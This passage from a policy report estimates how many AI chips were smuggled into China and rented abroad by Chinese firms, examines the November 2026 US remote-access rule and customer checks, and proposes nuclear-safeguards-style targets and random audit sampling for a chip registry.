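Keeping the rate fixed would also make smuggling appear to grow if an agency simply got better at catching it. Suppose investigators discover another case of 100,000 H100e. With 80% accuracy and 25% detection, the estimated total rises by 320,000. But the newly found chips might already have been part of the undetected 75%, in which case the total should stay the same and the detection rate should go up.

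### Counting sellers in China

Epoch AI bases a second estimate on the market inside China. Reporters can find sellers there because selling export-controlled chips is not illegal and sellers want to be visible to customers. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors, and a month later the New York Times found nearly 100 stores that claimed to have the chips.

The method multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells in a year. For 2024, Epoch assumes 38 to 150 sellers and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller. With 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each, which are near the middle of those ranges on a logarithmic scale, the total is 120,000 chips. Some buyers arrange their own imports, and Epoch's median assumption is that sellers handle 82% of the trade, so the total rises to 120,000 ÷ 0.82, or about 146,000.

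Sales per seller are the most uncertain part of the estimate, since the upper figure is almost 60 times the lower one. Reporters heard about individual orders, such as 200 to 300 chips at a time from one seller and a single order of 2,000 from another, but these are little help in estimating a seller's yearly sales. Adding up sellers' sales can also count the same chips twice. If a broker sells 500 chips to a shop and the shop sells them to a university, the total is 1,000.

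There was less reporting on the number of sellers for 2025, so Epoch widens that range to 20 to 200. It also allows for much larger sellers between April and July, when the US had banned exports of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of chips were smuggled in those months, including about $400 million through one seller.

The median estimate for both years is 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a buyer, so in principle this estimate should match the 530,000 from the listed cases. The two estimates agree within their wide intervals, but they would also have agreed if one had been three times the other.

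### Blending the two estimates

Epoch AI combines the two simulations by repeatedly drawing a random result from each and averaging the pair, with somewhat more weight on the listed cases. This produces the published median of 660,000 and the interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The median is higher than the average of 530,000 and 700,000 because both distributions have a long tail of high values. Averaging a typical draw from one with an extreme draw from the other raises the combined estimate.

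Averaging also makes the answer look more certain. The new lower limit of 290,000 is above both of the original lower limits, 180,000 and 230,000. The added certainty is justified if the two estimates are separate measurements whose errors tend to cancel, but not if the doubt is about which method to believe. In that case, an analyst could pick one of the two simulations at random for each draw, and the interval would start between 180,000 and 230,000 and end between 1.6 and 2.3 million.

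The errors probably don't cancel completely, because the two estimates share evidence. Five of the 12 listed cases are also in Epoch's table of sales inside China. Some of the servers in the Financial Times report may also be in the Supermicro indictment, but Epoch could not determine how many. Treating the published interval as somewhat too narrow, especially at its lower end, would be safer.

### The CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates

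Two other public estimates are close to Epoch's. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimates that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Its simulation covers small purchases through resellers and large purchases by front companies posing as cloud providers.

CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for listings of complete servers and 400 for listings of separate cards, which implied a total of around 100,000 H100s as of December 2024. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. A seller can advertise chips it doesn't have, and two sellers can advertise the same chips.

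ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article from a newsletter on Chinese technology, gives a total of 452,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of about 194,000 to 1.3 million.

| Estimate | 2024, chips | 2025, chips | Total to end of 2025, H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 140,000 | none | none |
| ChinaTalk | uses CNAS's figure | 216,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 | 280,000 | 660,000 |

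So there are two estimates for 2024, not three, and Epoch's is not fully independent because it took its assumptions about sellers from CNAS. For 2025, ChinaTalk ran a simulation similar to CNAS's and used the same Financial Times report and Supermicro case as Epoch. Epoch's list of cases is probably the most independent part of this work, but it also draws on many of the press reports that CNAS used.

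The estimates are also sensitive to single news stories. ChinaTalk raised its median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the Supermicro case became public.

Much of the remaining difference between the totals comes from assumptions about which chip models were smuggled. Epoch's estimate of the number of chips smuggled in 2025 is 30% higher than ChinaTalk's, but its estimate of their computing capacity is 54% higher because it assumes more Blackwells. For 2024, ChinaTalk counts each of CNAS's chips as one H100e. Epoch converts the same chips to 103,000 H100e because some are slower A100s. Using that figure would reduce ChinaTalk's total from 452,000 to about 415,000 H100e.

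As a check on ChinaTalk's estimate, a companion article estimated how much compute China would need to train and run its models. It got nearly the same total for all Chinese compute, 2.8 million H100e including chips rented abroad. But smuggled chips are only about 16% of that total, so doubling or removing them would leave it within ChinaTalk's range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The match is therefore very weak evidence of how many chips were smuggled.

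### Comparing both sides of a border

Analysts can use trade statistics to look for smuggling without starting from known cases. A legal shipment between two countries should appear as an export in one country's records and an import in the other's. Analysts call these paired records mirror data. If the importing country records much more than the exporting country, some exporters may have concealed where the goods were going.

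According to Juniewicz's figures, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a gap of $3.2 billion. An exporter of controlled servers has a reason not to declare China as the destination, but the Chinese buyer has much less reason to hide the purchase from Chinese customs.

If the whole difference were Blackwell servers at $36,000 to $49,000 per chip, it would represent 65,000 to 89,000 chips, or roughly 160,000 to 220,000 H100e. The chips from this one route would equal a quarter to a third of Epoch's median.

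There are innocent explanations for the sixfold difference, however. China records imports by the country where the goods were made, whereas an exporting country usually records where they are going next. If a Malaysian factory sells a server to a dealer in Hong Kong who sells it to a buyer in Shenzhen, Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong and China records an import from Malaysia. Import values also normally include freight and insurance, which export values don't, but this adds only a few per cent. In addition, many servers contain no controlled chips.

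An analyst could test some of this by adding Malaysia's exports to Hong Kong and seeing how much of the difference disappears, or by checking whether the difference grew when the US tightened its rules. But mirror data can also miss smuggling entirely, because the two countries' records will match if both the exporter and the importer misdescribe the goods, or if neither declares them. The difference is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for the amount smuggled. It also can't be added to Epoch's listed cases without the risk of counting some servers twice, because the two may overlap.

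Records of individual shipments give firmer evidence about far fewer chips. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched trade data for shipments explicitly recorded as containing restricted Nvidia chips. It identified 50 that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total. That is less than half a per cent of the Malaysian difference. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume, which must be right, because smugglers have a strong reason not to name the chips on customs forms.

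### Inferring a total from two lists

Ecologists have a method for counting animals they can't see. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, they catch some, mark them and put them back. Later they make a second catch and look at how many of those fish have marks. This is capture–recapture, and in principle it works with any two lists that partly overlap:

estimated total = (items on list A × items on list B) ÷ items on both lists

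Suppose journalists have found 60 smuggled consignments of chips and prosecutors have found 40, with 12 on both lists. The prosecutors found 12 of the journalists' 60, or 20%. If they were equally likely to find any other consignment, their 40 are 20% of all consignments, and the total is 60 × 40 ÷ 12 = 200. The two lists together contain 88 different consignments, so 112 remain undiscovered and the detection rate is 44%. Epoch had to assume a value for this rate.

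The formula requires the lists to be independent, meaning that being on one doesn't change a consignment's chance of being on the other. If journalists read indictments, or prosecutors open cases after reading the news, the overlap grows. With 24 shared consignments instead of 12, the estimated total falls from 200 to 100, and detection appears much better than it is. If journalists and prosecutors avoided each other's cases, the overlap would shrink and the estimate would be too high.

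Two lists can be dependent even when neither is copied from the other. Suppose there are 200 smuggled consignments, half from careless smugglers and half from careful ones. Journalists find 50 of the careless consignments and 10 of the careful ones, and prosecutors find 36 and 4. On average, about 18 of the careless consignments will be on both lists, and almost none of the careful ones. The formula then gives 60 × 40 ÷ 18, or about 130, which is a third too low. Estimates of smuggling will nearly always have this problem, because the best-hidden chips are hard for everyone to find.

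Epoch AI's tables show how this method can give an estimate that is far too low. The table of diverted chips has 12 cases, the table of sales inside China has six that include a number of chips, and five cases appear in both. The formula gives 12 × 6 ÷ 5, or about 14 cases. The two tables already contain 13 distinct cases, so only one would be left to discover, even though reporters had found dozens of sellers. The overlap is large because a single news story often described both how the chips left the supply chain and who bought them. Epoch does not use the tables to make this kind of estimate.

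Better lists would come from sources that work separately, such as Chinese procurement records. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Costello (2026), at the data company WireScreen, analysed more than 3,800 military and government procurement records and traced a network of 374 companies. An analyst could compare purchases like these with, for example, chips seen by foreign repair firms or named in court documents.

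But the lists would have to identify the same chips in the same way. A procurement notice might list eight H100s while an indictment gives only the value of a whole shipment, and without serial numbers nobody can tell whether those eight chips were part of it. Comparing C4ADS's list with WireScreen's would not help much either, since both come from procurement records and would miss the same purchases. Private companies don't publish procurement notices, so with these records the method could at most estimate how many smuggled chips have gone to universities, the military and the government.

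## Known chips with unknown users

Nvidia found 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites, and the dispute over the company is about some 50,000 others that it did not find there. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) reported that Megaspeed provides computing power to Chinese companies. Even if an inspector confirmed that all 86,000 chips are at their declared sites, which would make coverage of those chips 100%, the inspector could still not know who was training models on them.

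### Owners and users

Most AI developers rent their chips. Google, Meta and xAI own large fleets, but OpenAI has relied on Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and others, and Anthropic mainly on Amazon and Google. The account of the world's chips at the end of 2025 attributed 79% of capacity to named companies, which did not include OpenAI or Anthropic. Yet by Epoch AI's estimates, the two had access to about 2.9 million H100e, nearly 15% of the world total.

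Several companies can separate the owner of the chips from the developer using them, and each company's records show only its own customers. For example, an investment fund might own the chips and hire an operator to run them, the operator might lease half to a reseller, and the reseller might rent those by the week to a start-up in another country.

A cloud company usually can't see what a customer is computing, but it knows how many chips the customer has and for how long. It can use this to estimate the largest training run the customer could do on those chips. For example, a customer that rents 20,000 H100s for 90 days and achieves 40% utilisation can perform about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is enough for one run well above the EU's threshold or six runs just below it, but the customer might also be running a chatbot and not training anything. An official can use the rental record to identify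 the customer, but has to ask the customer what the chips were used for.

Chips also change users much more often than they change locations. A chip may stay at one address for years and have five users in a month, so a list of users compiled in January may be of little use in March.

### How much Chinese firms rent abroad

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese firms can use about 1.03 million H100e in data centres outside China, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. That is more than it estimates for Chinese-made chips (904,000), legal imports (460,000) or smuggled chips (452,000). On these figures, a perfect registry of every chip inside China, including smuggled ones, would cover about 64% of the computing capacity available to Chinese firms. The share would be 75% at the low end of the range for rented overseas capacity and 50% at the high end.

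The estimate comes from a simulation that assigns a range to each known project, such as the clusters that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba use in Southeast Asia, then multiplies the total to allow for unreported rentals. That multiplier is a guess, much like the detection rate in the smuggling estimates. The largest single uncertainty is a ByteDance cluster with Oracle in Johor, Malaysia. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their capacity served Chinese firms, and none would say. BIS did not estimate the size of the problem either when it announced new controls in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026).

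ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese firms can use this capacity for large training runs, because signals take too long to travel between China and the data centres. A commenter objected that this delay shouldn't prevent training, and is probably right. The chips that need to exchange data constantly are all in the same building. The developer only needs to send instructions and collect the finished model, and can deliver the training data in advance.

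Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025) describes one such case from a Wall Street Journal story, in which Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data. They intended to build AI models on advanced Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centres and take the models back to China. The chips did not have to leave the data centres, so a location check would have found nothing wrong.

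Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking whether anyone had broken domestic law. It added that servers with AI chips were not controlled goods under Malaysian law, and that data centres could make their own commercial decisions but could not circumvent export controls.

American law allowed much of this. BIS said in a 2009 opinion that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to its export rules, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies could therefore rent thousands of H100s abroad, even if they could not legally buy any.

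### The American rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) narrowed this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Its main provision, set out in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), introduces a licence requirement for exporting, re-exporting or transferring advanced chips with "knowledge" that they will go to a data centre providing a "significant volume of computing power" to certain companies. These are companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS will decide applications case by case.

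"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure of chip speed. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that this capacity can be at one data centre or across "linked data centers", whose networks let them share resources and operate as a unit. Without the rule on linked sites, an operator could split a Chinese customer's chips among ten connected buildings and stay below the threshold in each. The law firm advises operators with several sites to consider separating the capacity that serves Chinese customers from the rest, so how a company lays out its network may partly determine what counts towards the threshold.

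The rule also applies to chips that are already abroad. If a data centre starts providing that much computing power to a Chinese company after the chips arrive, the owner or operator needs a licence. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one or "face future export restrictions". The applications could give BIS its first real count of large Chinese customers overseas, though it would omit the customers of any operator that decided not to apply.

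Under a second provision, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. BIS considers the risk of diversion through these five countries higher than normal. Chips for companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States are exempt if someone reports them.

Accounts differ on who must report. Stan (2026) writes in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the exempt companies file monthly reports, whereas Morrison Foerster writes that whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips must report. The law firm is more likely to be right on a point like this. The difference matters because an exporter knows what it shipped and to whom, but only the company running the data centre knows who is renting the chips. If exporters report, BIS will get a useful record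 of deliveries but learn little about users.

The exemption covers only the licence requirement for the five countries. The first provision would still apply to an American cloud company in Malaysia that had a large Chinese customer.

### The threshold in chips and months

A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

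990 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s perform 760 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.40 = 3.0 × 10^17 operations per second. A run of 10^25 FLOP would take them:

10^25 ÷ (3.0 × 10^17) = 3.3 × 10^7 seconds, or about a year

A run of 10^26 FLOP that stayed under the threshold would take more than ten years. That is too long for a frontier training run to be useful, so the threshold is low enough for its main purpose.

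Smaller jobs can still fit below it. The earlier distillation example required 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which 760 H100s could perform in about 50 days. Training with 8-bit numbers would roughly halve all these times without changing the chips' TPP, because each operation uses half as many bits.

Chinese firms would struggle to rent 1.03 million H100e in lots below the threshold, because they would need about 1,350 separate, unlinked data centres. A single developer could rent 750 H100s from each of just 20 unrelated companies and have 15,000, enough for 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP in three months. Using them all for a single run would be hard, because the sites would have to exchange data over long distances, and connecting them might also make them "linked". But each operator would know about only 750 chips and could honestly believe that it needed no licence.

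It is less clear how the threshold applies to several small customers. The rule's preamble refers to computing power for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster refers to "companies". If ten unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 100 H100s at the same site, the site is above the threshold if their capacity is added together and far below it if each start-up is counted separately. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and both the threshold and how capacity is added up could change.

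By design, the rule also leaves out a lot of computing. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, point out that Chinese companies may legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. Nvidia's sale of a chip to an American data centre is not an export, so it does not require a licence. About 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the US. The House has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, according to Tang, but the Senate has not.

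Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for a social media feed, are also exempt. The same chips can train a language model, so checking the exemption requires knowing both who the customer is and what it is running.

The main provision does not cover customers from most other countries. An Indian or French developer could rent 50,000 H100s without appearing in any licence application as a user. BIS wrote the rule to restrict Chinese access, and it will do little to help measure what share of all large training runs is accounted for.

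### Checking who the customer is

A more general approach is to require cloud companies to identify their customers, as banks must before opening an account. This is called Know Your Customer (KYC). A cloud company would ask for a customer's registration documents, find out who owns and controls it, compare the names with government blacklists, and repeat the checks if the ownership changed or the rental grew sharply.

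Parts of this are already compulsory. The November rule requires data centres to carry out "robust due diligence", including on indirect Chinese ownership. An earlier BIS rule on selling certain chips to China, published in the Federal Register in January 2026, requires the recipient to use KYC procedures to keep out unauthorised remote users. That rule depends on Chinese buyers policing their own customers, which seems optimistic. The Biden administration proposed a broader KYC regulation in January 2024, and ChinaTalk is still urging the government to implement it.

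These checks would supply a second coverage figure, for users instead of chips:

share of use identified = chip-hours used by identified companies ÷ all chip-hours available

Suppose a country has 100,000 H100s running all month, and inspectors have confirmed the location of 95,000. Owners use 40,000 of those themselves and rent 20,000 to well-known developers. Another 25,000 go to resellers who don't reveal their customers, and 10,000 go to companies whose owners nobody has identified.

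| What is known | H100s | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 95,000 | 95% |
| User, without customer checks | 60,000 | 60% |
| User, if resellers identify their customers | 85,000 | 85% |

The checks raise the share accounted for by 25 percentage points without finding any more chips. The 10,000 chips with unidentified renters deserve more attention than their share suggests, because together they could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about ten months.

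An official who knows who used a set of chips can compare that use with the developer's declaration, although knowing the user does not identify a training run. The customer with 20,000 H100s for 90 days used 43 million chip-hours. If it declared no run above 10^25 FLOP, the official can ask what it used the chips for.

Guidance accompanying the January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule told providers to ask in some cases whether a customer intended to export the model it was training, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). That question would have applied to the engineers with the hard drives. BIS never enforced the rule, and the November rule formally rescinded it.

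### Privacy, cost and enforcement

Customer checks raise the same worries about commercial secrecy as a register of training runs, because rental records reveal roughly how large a developer's next model could be. ChinaTalk supports customer checks but accepts that they raise privacy problems and could expose cloud companies to legal liability.

The usual reply is that a provider would pass on only names, owners and chip-hours, most of which it already has for billing, and would not look at data or code. A threshold would also exclude most customers. At $2 per chip-hour, renting 760 H100s costs about $13 million a year, well beyond the budget of a university group or a small start-up. This reply is convincing for American customers, but a European company might still object to giving the US government a record of its computing, and could move to a provider outside American control.

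Lost business costs more than the checks, which should be cheap compared with a $13 million contract. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, relays a CNBC report, based on two unnamed sources, that sellers have told neoclouds (newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) they will get no chips if any of the capacity goes to Chinese companies. Nvidia's own limit had been half the capacity. Since the rule took effect, thousands of B300s, a recent Nvidia chip, have gone up for sale. B300 rental prices have fallen about 7% in a month, though the rule may not be the only cause. Nanos and colleagues add that banks have reportedly put some loans for related projects on hold.

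The sellers' condition goes much further than the rule, which lets a data centre rent a few hundred chips to a Chinese company without a licence. Supporters can fairly say the rule was meant to make large Chinese rentals harder, but the condition also affects small ones. If honest small customers can no longer rent openly, some will rent through a front company in another country, and a smaller share of users will be identifiable.

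Front companies are also the main difficulty for enforcement. A firm in Singapore with a local director and bank account might pass a paper check while working for a developer in Shenzhen. Data centre operators want the rent, so they have little reason to look closely. The rule tries to counter this by making due diligence compulsory. In American export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so an operator can't ignore fairly obvious signs, such as a customer with no products and few staff spending $13 million a year on computing.

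BIS has limited power to check how well a foreign operator has done this. It can refuse the operator future chips, which matters a great deal if the operator is still expanding but very little if it already has all it needs. It has also threatened import restrictions and stricter licensing for countries that tolerate evasion. Singapore's ministries responded that they "do not condone" companies using ties to Singapore to get around other countries' export controls, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026). The ministries were consulting affected companies about the effect on business, not offering to inspect customer lists.

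## Setting the target and auditing the reported share

Whoever sets a coverage target has to decide how many chips may stay unaccounted for, and a small percentage of a large total can be a lot of computing. Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled into China, 660,000 H100e, is about 3% of the world total. A registry that listed every other chip would therefore report 97% coverage. But if all the smuggled chips were in one cluster running at 40% utilisation, they would perform

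660,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 = 2.6 × 10^20 operations per second

At that speed, a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 380,000 seconds, or 4.4 days.

The smuggled chips are probably far less concentrated than that. The sellers that reporters found in China mostly handled a few dozen to 2,000 chips at a time, and 2,000 H100s would take about four years to complete the same run. A buyer who collected chips from hundreds of sellers would get a mix of generations that is awkward to use as one machine. Based on CoreWeave's ratio of power to computing capacity, the cluster would also need about 0.7 gigawatts, and a site that size is hard to hide from satellites.

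Epoch AI estimates that the servers in the Supermicro indictment, the largest alleged case, amount to about 141,000 H100e, which could finish the run in three weeks if they were all in one place. They probably weren't, because prosecutors describe several brokers and purchasers, though one large company could have been behind several of the purchases.

The size of the total matters as much as the percentage. Here is what 95% coverage leaves out for different totals, again assuming that the missing chips are all together:

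| Total, H100e | Missing at 95% coverage | Time to perform 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 19 months |
| 1 million | 50,000 | 2 months |
| 3.6 million (outside the US and China) | 180,000 | 16 days |
| 20 million (world) | 1 million | 3 days |

A target of 95% is therefore quite strict for a small country and very loose for the world. It also gets looser as the total grows.

### How nuclear inspectors set their goals

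The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons, has the same problem. A country could account for 99.9% of its plutonium and still be missing enough for a bomb. The agency therefore bases its inspection goals on an amount of material and the time needed to turn it into a weapon.

A significant quantity is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, after allowing for losses in manufacture. The IAEA's safeguards glossary sets it at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

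The time needed to turn nuclear material into bomb components depends on its form. Plutonium metal could be converted in 7 to 10 days, whereas low-enriched uranium would take 3 to 12 months. An earlier edition of the IAEA's glossary gives the standard goals for detecting a loss: one month for fresh material directly usable in a weapon, three months for directly usable material still inside spent fuel, and a year for material that needs further enrichment or irradiation. The agency can allow longer in countries where it has found no sign of undeclared material.

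Inspectors also choose a target probability of detecting a loss, usually 90%, 50% or 20%. Even a 20% chance of getting caught might deter a government planning a diversion.

To find out whether anything is missing, inspectors calculate the "material unaccounted for" (MUF):

MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

Some MUF is normal at plants that process material in bulk, because measurements are never exact and some material sticks to the pipes. The glossary gives an expected uncertainty of 1% for a plant that separates plutonium from spent fuel. If the plant handles 800 kg of plutonium between stocktakes, the uncertainty is 8 kg, which is one significant quantity. At sites that only store countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, MUF should be zero, and any other result means something is wrong.

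Chips are countable items too. Suppose a data centre starts the year with 40,000 chips, receives 12,000, sends away 3,000 and finishes with 48,200. The MUF is 800. Measurement error can't explain it, so either the records are wrong or 800 chips are missing.

### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

The methods of concealment are similar. The glossary lists replacing missing items with dummies, borrowing material from another site during an inspection, and overstating how much has been thrown away, which is equivalent to falsely claiming that chips have been scrapped.

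Both systems also have trouble with undeclared material. The IAEA (2020) reported that in 2019, the 131 countries for which it had a tailored inspection plan held 97% of the nuclear material already under safeguards in countries with comprehensive agreements, measured in significant quantities. That total would not have included a secret stock. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995) reports that investigators learned after the 1991 Gulf War of a large covert weapons programme in Iraq, partly located near research sites that the IAEA was inspecting. The IAEA responded by trying to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct.

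Nuclear inspectors have some advantages that chip inspectors would lack. They can wipe a surface and find microscopic particles of uranium, but chips leave no such trace in a room after they are removed. Countries have also accepted nuclear inspections by treaty, whereas no treaty gives anyone a right to inspect chips.

The amount that matters is also less stable for chips than for plutonium. Eight kilograms of plutonium is as dangerous now as in 1970, but the number of chips needed for a worrying model falls when chips get faster or algorithms improve. An agency would have to revise its significant quantity regularly and publish each change. It also couldn't tell from a stocktake what the chips are computing.

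### Turning this into a goal for chips

About 32,000 H100s can complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in three months. An agency worried about runs of that size could set its significant quantity at 32,000 H100e and aim for a 90% chance of noticing within a month that this many have left their declared sites. Noticing within a month would leave the agency about two months to act before the run finished.

A percentage cannot easily serve the same purpose. With 20 million H100e in the world, having fewer than 32,000 missing means coverage above 99.8%, and nobody knows the total that precisely. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that its chip-ownership data had counted some of Oracle's chips twice, inflating the world total by about 1 million H100e, or 5%. The error was larger than Epoch AI's median estimate of all smuggling. Correcting it would have raised the coverage of a registry listing 18 million H100e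 from 86% to 90%.

So a target measured against an estimated total shouldn't be more precise than the estimate, and even 95% is probably too precise for a worldwide target. A target for exported chips can be stricter because the denominator is a list of recorded shipments. If exporters have recorded 100,000 chips, somebody can check a claim that 99% of them are confirmed at their declared sites. It makes sense to set both a percentage target, to keep the registry growing, and a quantity goal like the one above, to limit how much could be unaccounted for.

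### How many chips to check

An auditor doesn't have to visit every chip. If a share p of the listed chips is missing, the chance that one randomly chosen chip is present is 1 − p, and the chance that n of them are all present is (1 − p)^n. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip, the auditor needs this to be no more than 0.05, which gives

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

rounded up to a whole number.

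| Share missing | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 2,302 |
| 1% | 299 | 230 |
| 5% | 59 | 45 |
| 10% | 29 | 22 |

The size of the registry hardly affects the number of checks needed unless the registry is small. The IAEA's version of the formula accounts for registry size, and for a registry of 1,000 chips with 10 missing, it gives 259 checks instead of 299.

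This method needs surprisingly few checks to meet the quantity goal. If the 3.6 million H100e outside the US and China were all listed H100s, 32,000 missing chips would be 0.9% of them, and 258 random checks a month would give a 90% chance of finding at least one missing chip. That is about 3,100 checks a year, compared with 3.6 million to check every chip once. Travel would be the main cost, since the 258 chips could be in nearly as many buildings.

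But finding one missing chip doesn't show that 32,000 are missing. If 1% of chips are away for repair and their owners haven't updated the registry, a sample of 299 will include at least one of them 95% of the time. The auditor has to follow up each case before drawing a conclusion.

Confirming that a target has been met is also different from looking for a loss. If an auditor checks 59 chips and all are present, the auditor can be 95% confident that at least 95% of the listed chips are in place. But an honestly kept registry with 96% of its chips in place would pass that test only 9% of the time, because 59 checks would find two or three missing chips on average. A larger sample is fairer because it leaves room for some missing chips. With 1,000 checks, the auditor can allow up to 38 and still be 95% confident that the target has been met. A registry with 97% of its chips in place would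 then pass about 94% of the time.

Detecting forbidden training on chips that are still in place takes far more checks. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a system in which chips would occasionally save a record of the model they were training, for inspectors to read later. With 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 a year to have a 90% chance of catching a run of 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end. They would have to check so many because such a run needs only about 1,300 of those chips for a month. Shavit assumed that one inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, so the job would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. That seems affordable, but current chips don't keep such records, and the system can't detect runs on chips that inspectors don't know about.

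Sampling from a registry has the same limit. It can find listed chips that have disappeared, but not chips that were never listed. To look for those, the auditor has to pick chips in data centres, repair shops and second-hand sales and check whether the registry includes them. If 4 out of 200 are unlisted, about 2% of the chips in the places the auditor could enter are unregistered. The share is probably higher in places the auditor couldn't enter.

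### Random and unannounced checks

The formula works only if every listed chip has the same chance of selection. Suppose a registry covers 20 data centres of equal size and one of them is empty, so 5% of the listed chips are missing. An auditor who draws 59 chips at random from the whole list has a 95% chance of noticing, but one who picks a single data centre at random and counts every chip in it has a 5% chance. That auditor would need to visit 19 sites to reach 95%. If the owner suggests which sites to visit, the owner can leave out the empty one.

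The allegations in the Supermicro case, which are still unproven, illustrate what an owner can do with advance notice. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the defendants staged thousands of non-working dummy servers for an audit by the manufacturer in August 2025. Before a later Commerce Department inspection, one defendant and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to peel off serial-number stickers, which they then attached to dummies, and surveillance cameras recorded them. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) adds that, according to the indictment, one defendant arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases so that the buyer would appear to have enough space for its servers.

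Smugglers had apparently used this trick before. A December 2024 investigation by The Information found that they copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines when they heard that an inspection was coming. Gregory Allen quoted the investigation in testimony to Congress in 2025.

To catch a dummy chip, the auditor has to both select it and recognise it as fake. If 1% of the chips are dummies and the auditor recognises only half of the dummies selected, the audit needs 598 checks instead of 299. If the auditor reads only the stickers and the stickers are perfect, no sample is large enough. A good check therefore includes switching the server on, having the chip sign a fresh message with its secret key, and timing it on a standard calculation. Shavit suggests that owners who don't want inspectors in their buildings could send the selected chips to a neutral site,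 which would also make dummies much less useful.

Nuclear inspectors usually give notice of at least 24 hours for the most sensitive material and at least a week for the rest, but they can make some routine visits unannounced. They can also inspect several sites at the same time, so that owners can't move the same items from one to the next. Chip inspectors should also use unannounced visits and simultaneous inspections, because servers are much easier to transport than nuclear fuel.

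### How funded targets get gamed

Smugglers have a reason to distort coverage, and so do an agency's own staff if its budget or reputation depends on the number. The staff may distort it too, sometimes without breaking any rule.

The clearest evidence comes from childhood vaccination. From 2000, the vaccine alliance GAVI offered poor countries $20 for each additional child they reported as immunised against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. *Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives* (Lim and colleagues, 2008) compared those reports with household surveys. The 51 countries receiving payments reported 13.9 million additional immunised children, but the surveys indicated 7.4 million, with an uncertainty interval of 5.7 to 9.2 million. GAVI paid $290 million when about $150 million was due.

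The University of Washington's *Global childhood immunization coverage growing at only half the officially reported rate* (2008) notes that eight of the 51 countries understated their increase, and one of the researchers thought poor record-keeping might explain part of the gap. But the gaps began to widen when the funding started. GAVI suspended the payments while it reviewed the findings and pointed out that the study had found no misuse of the money.

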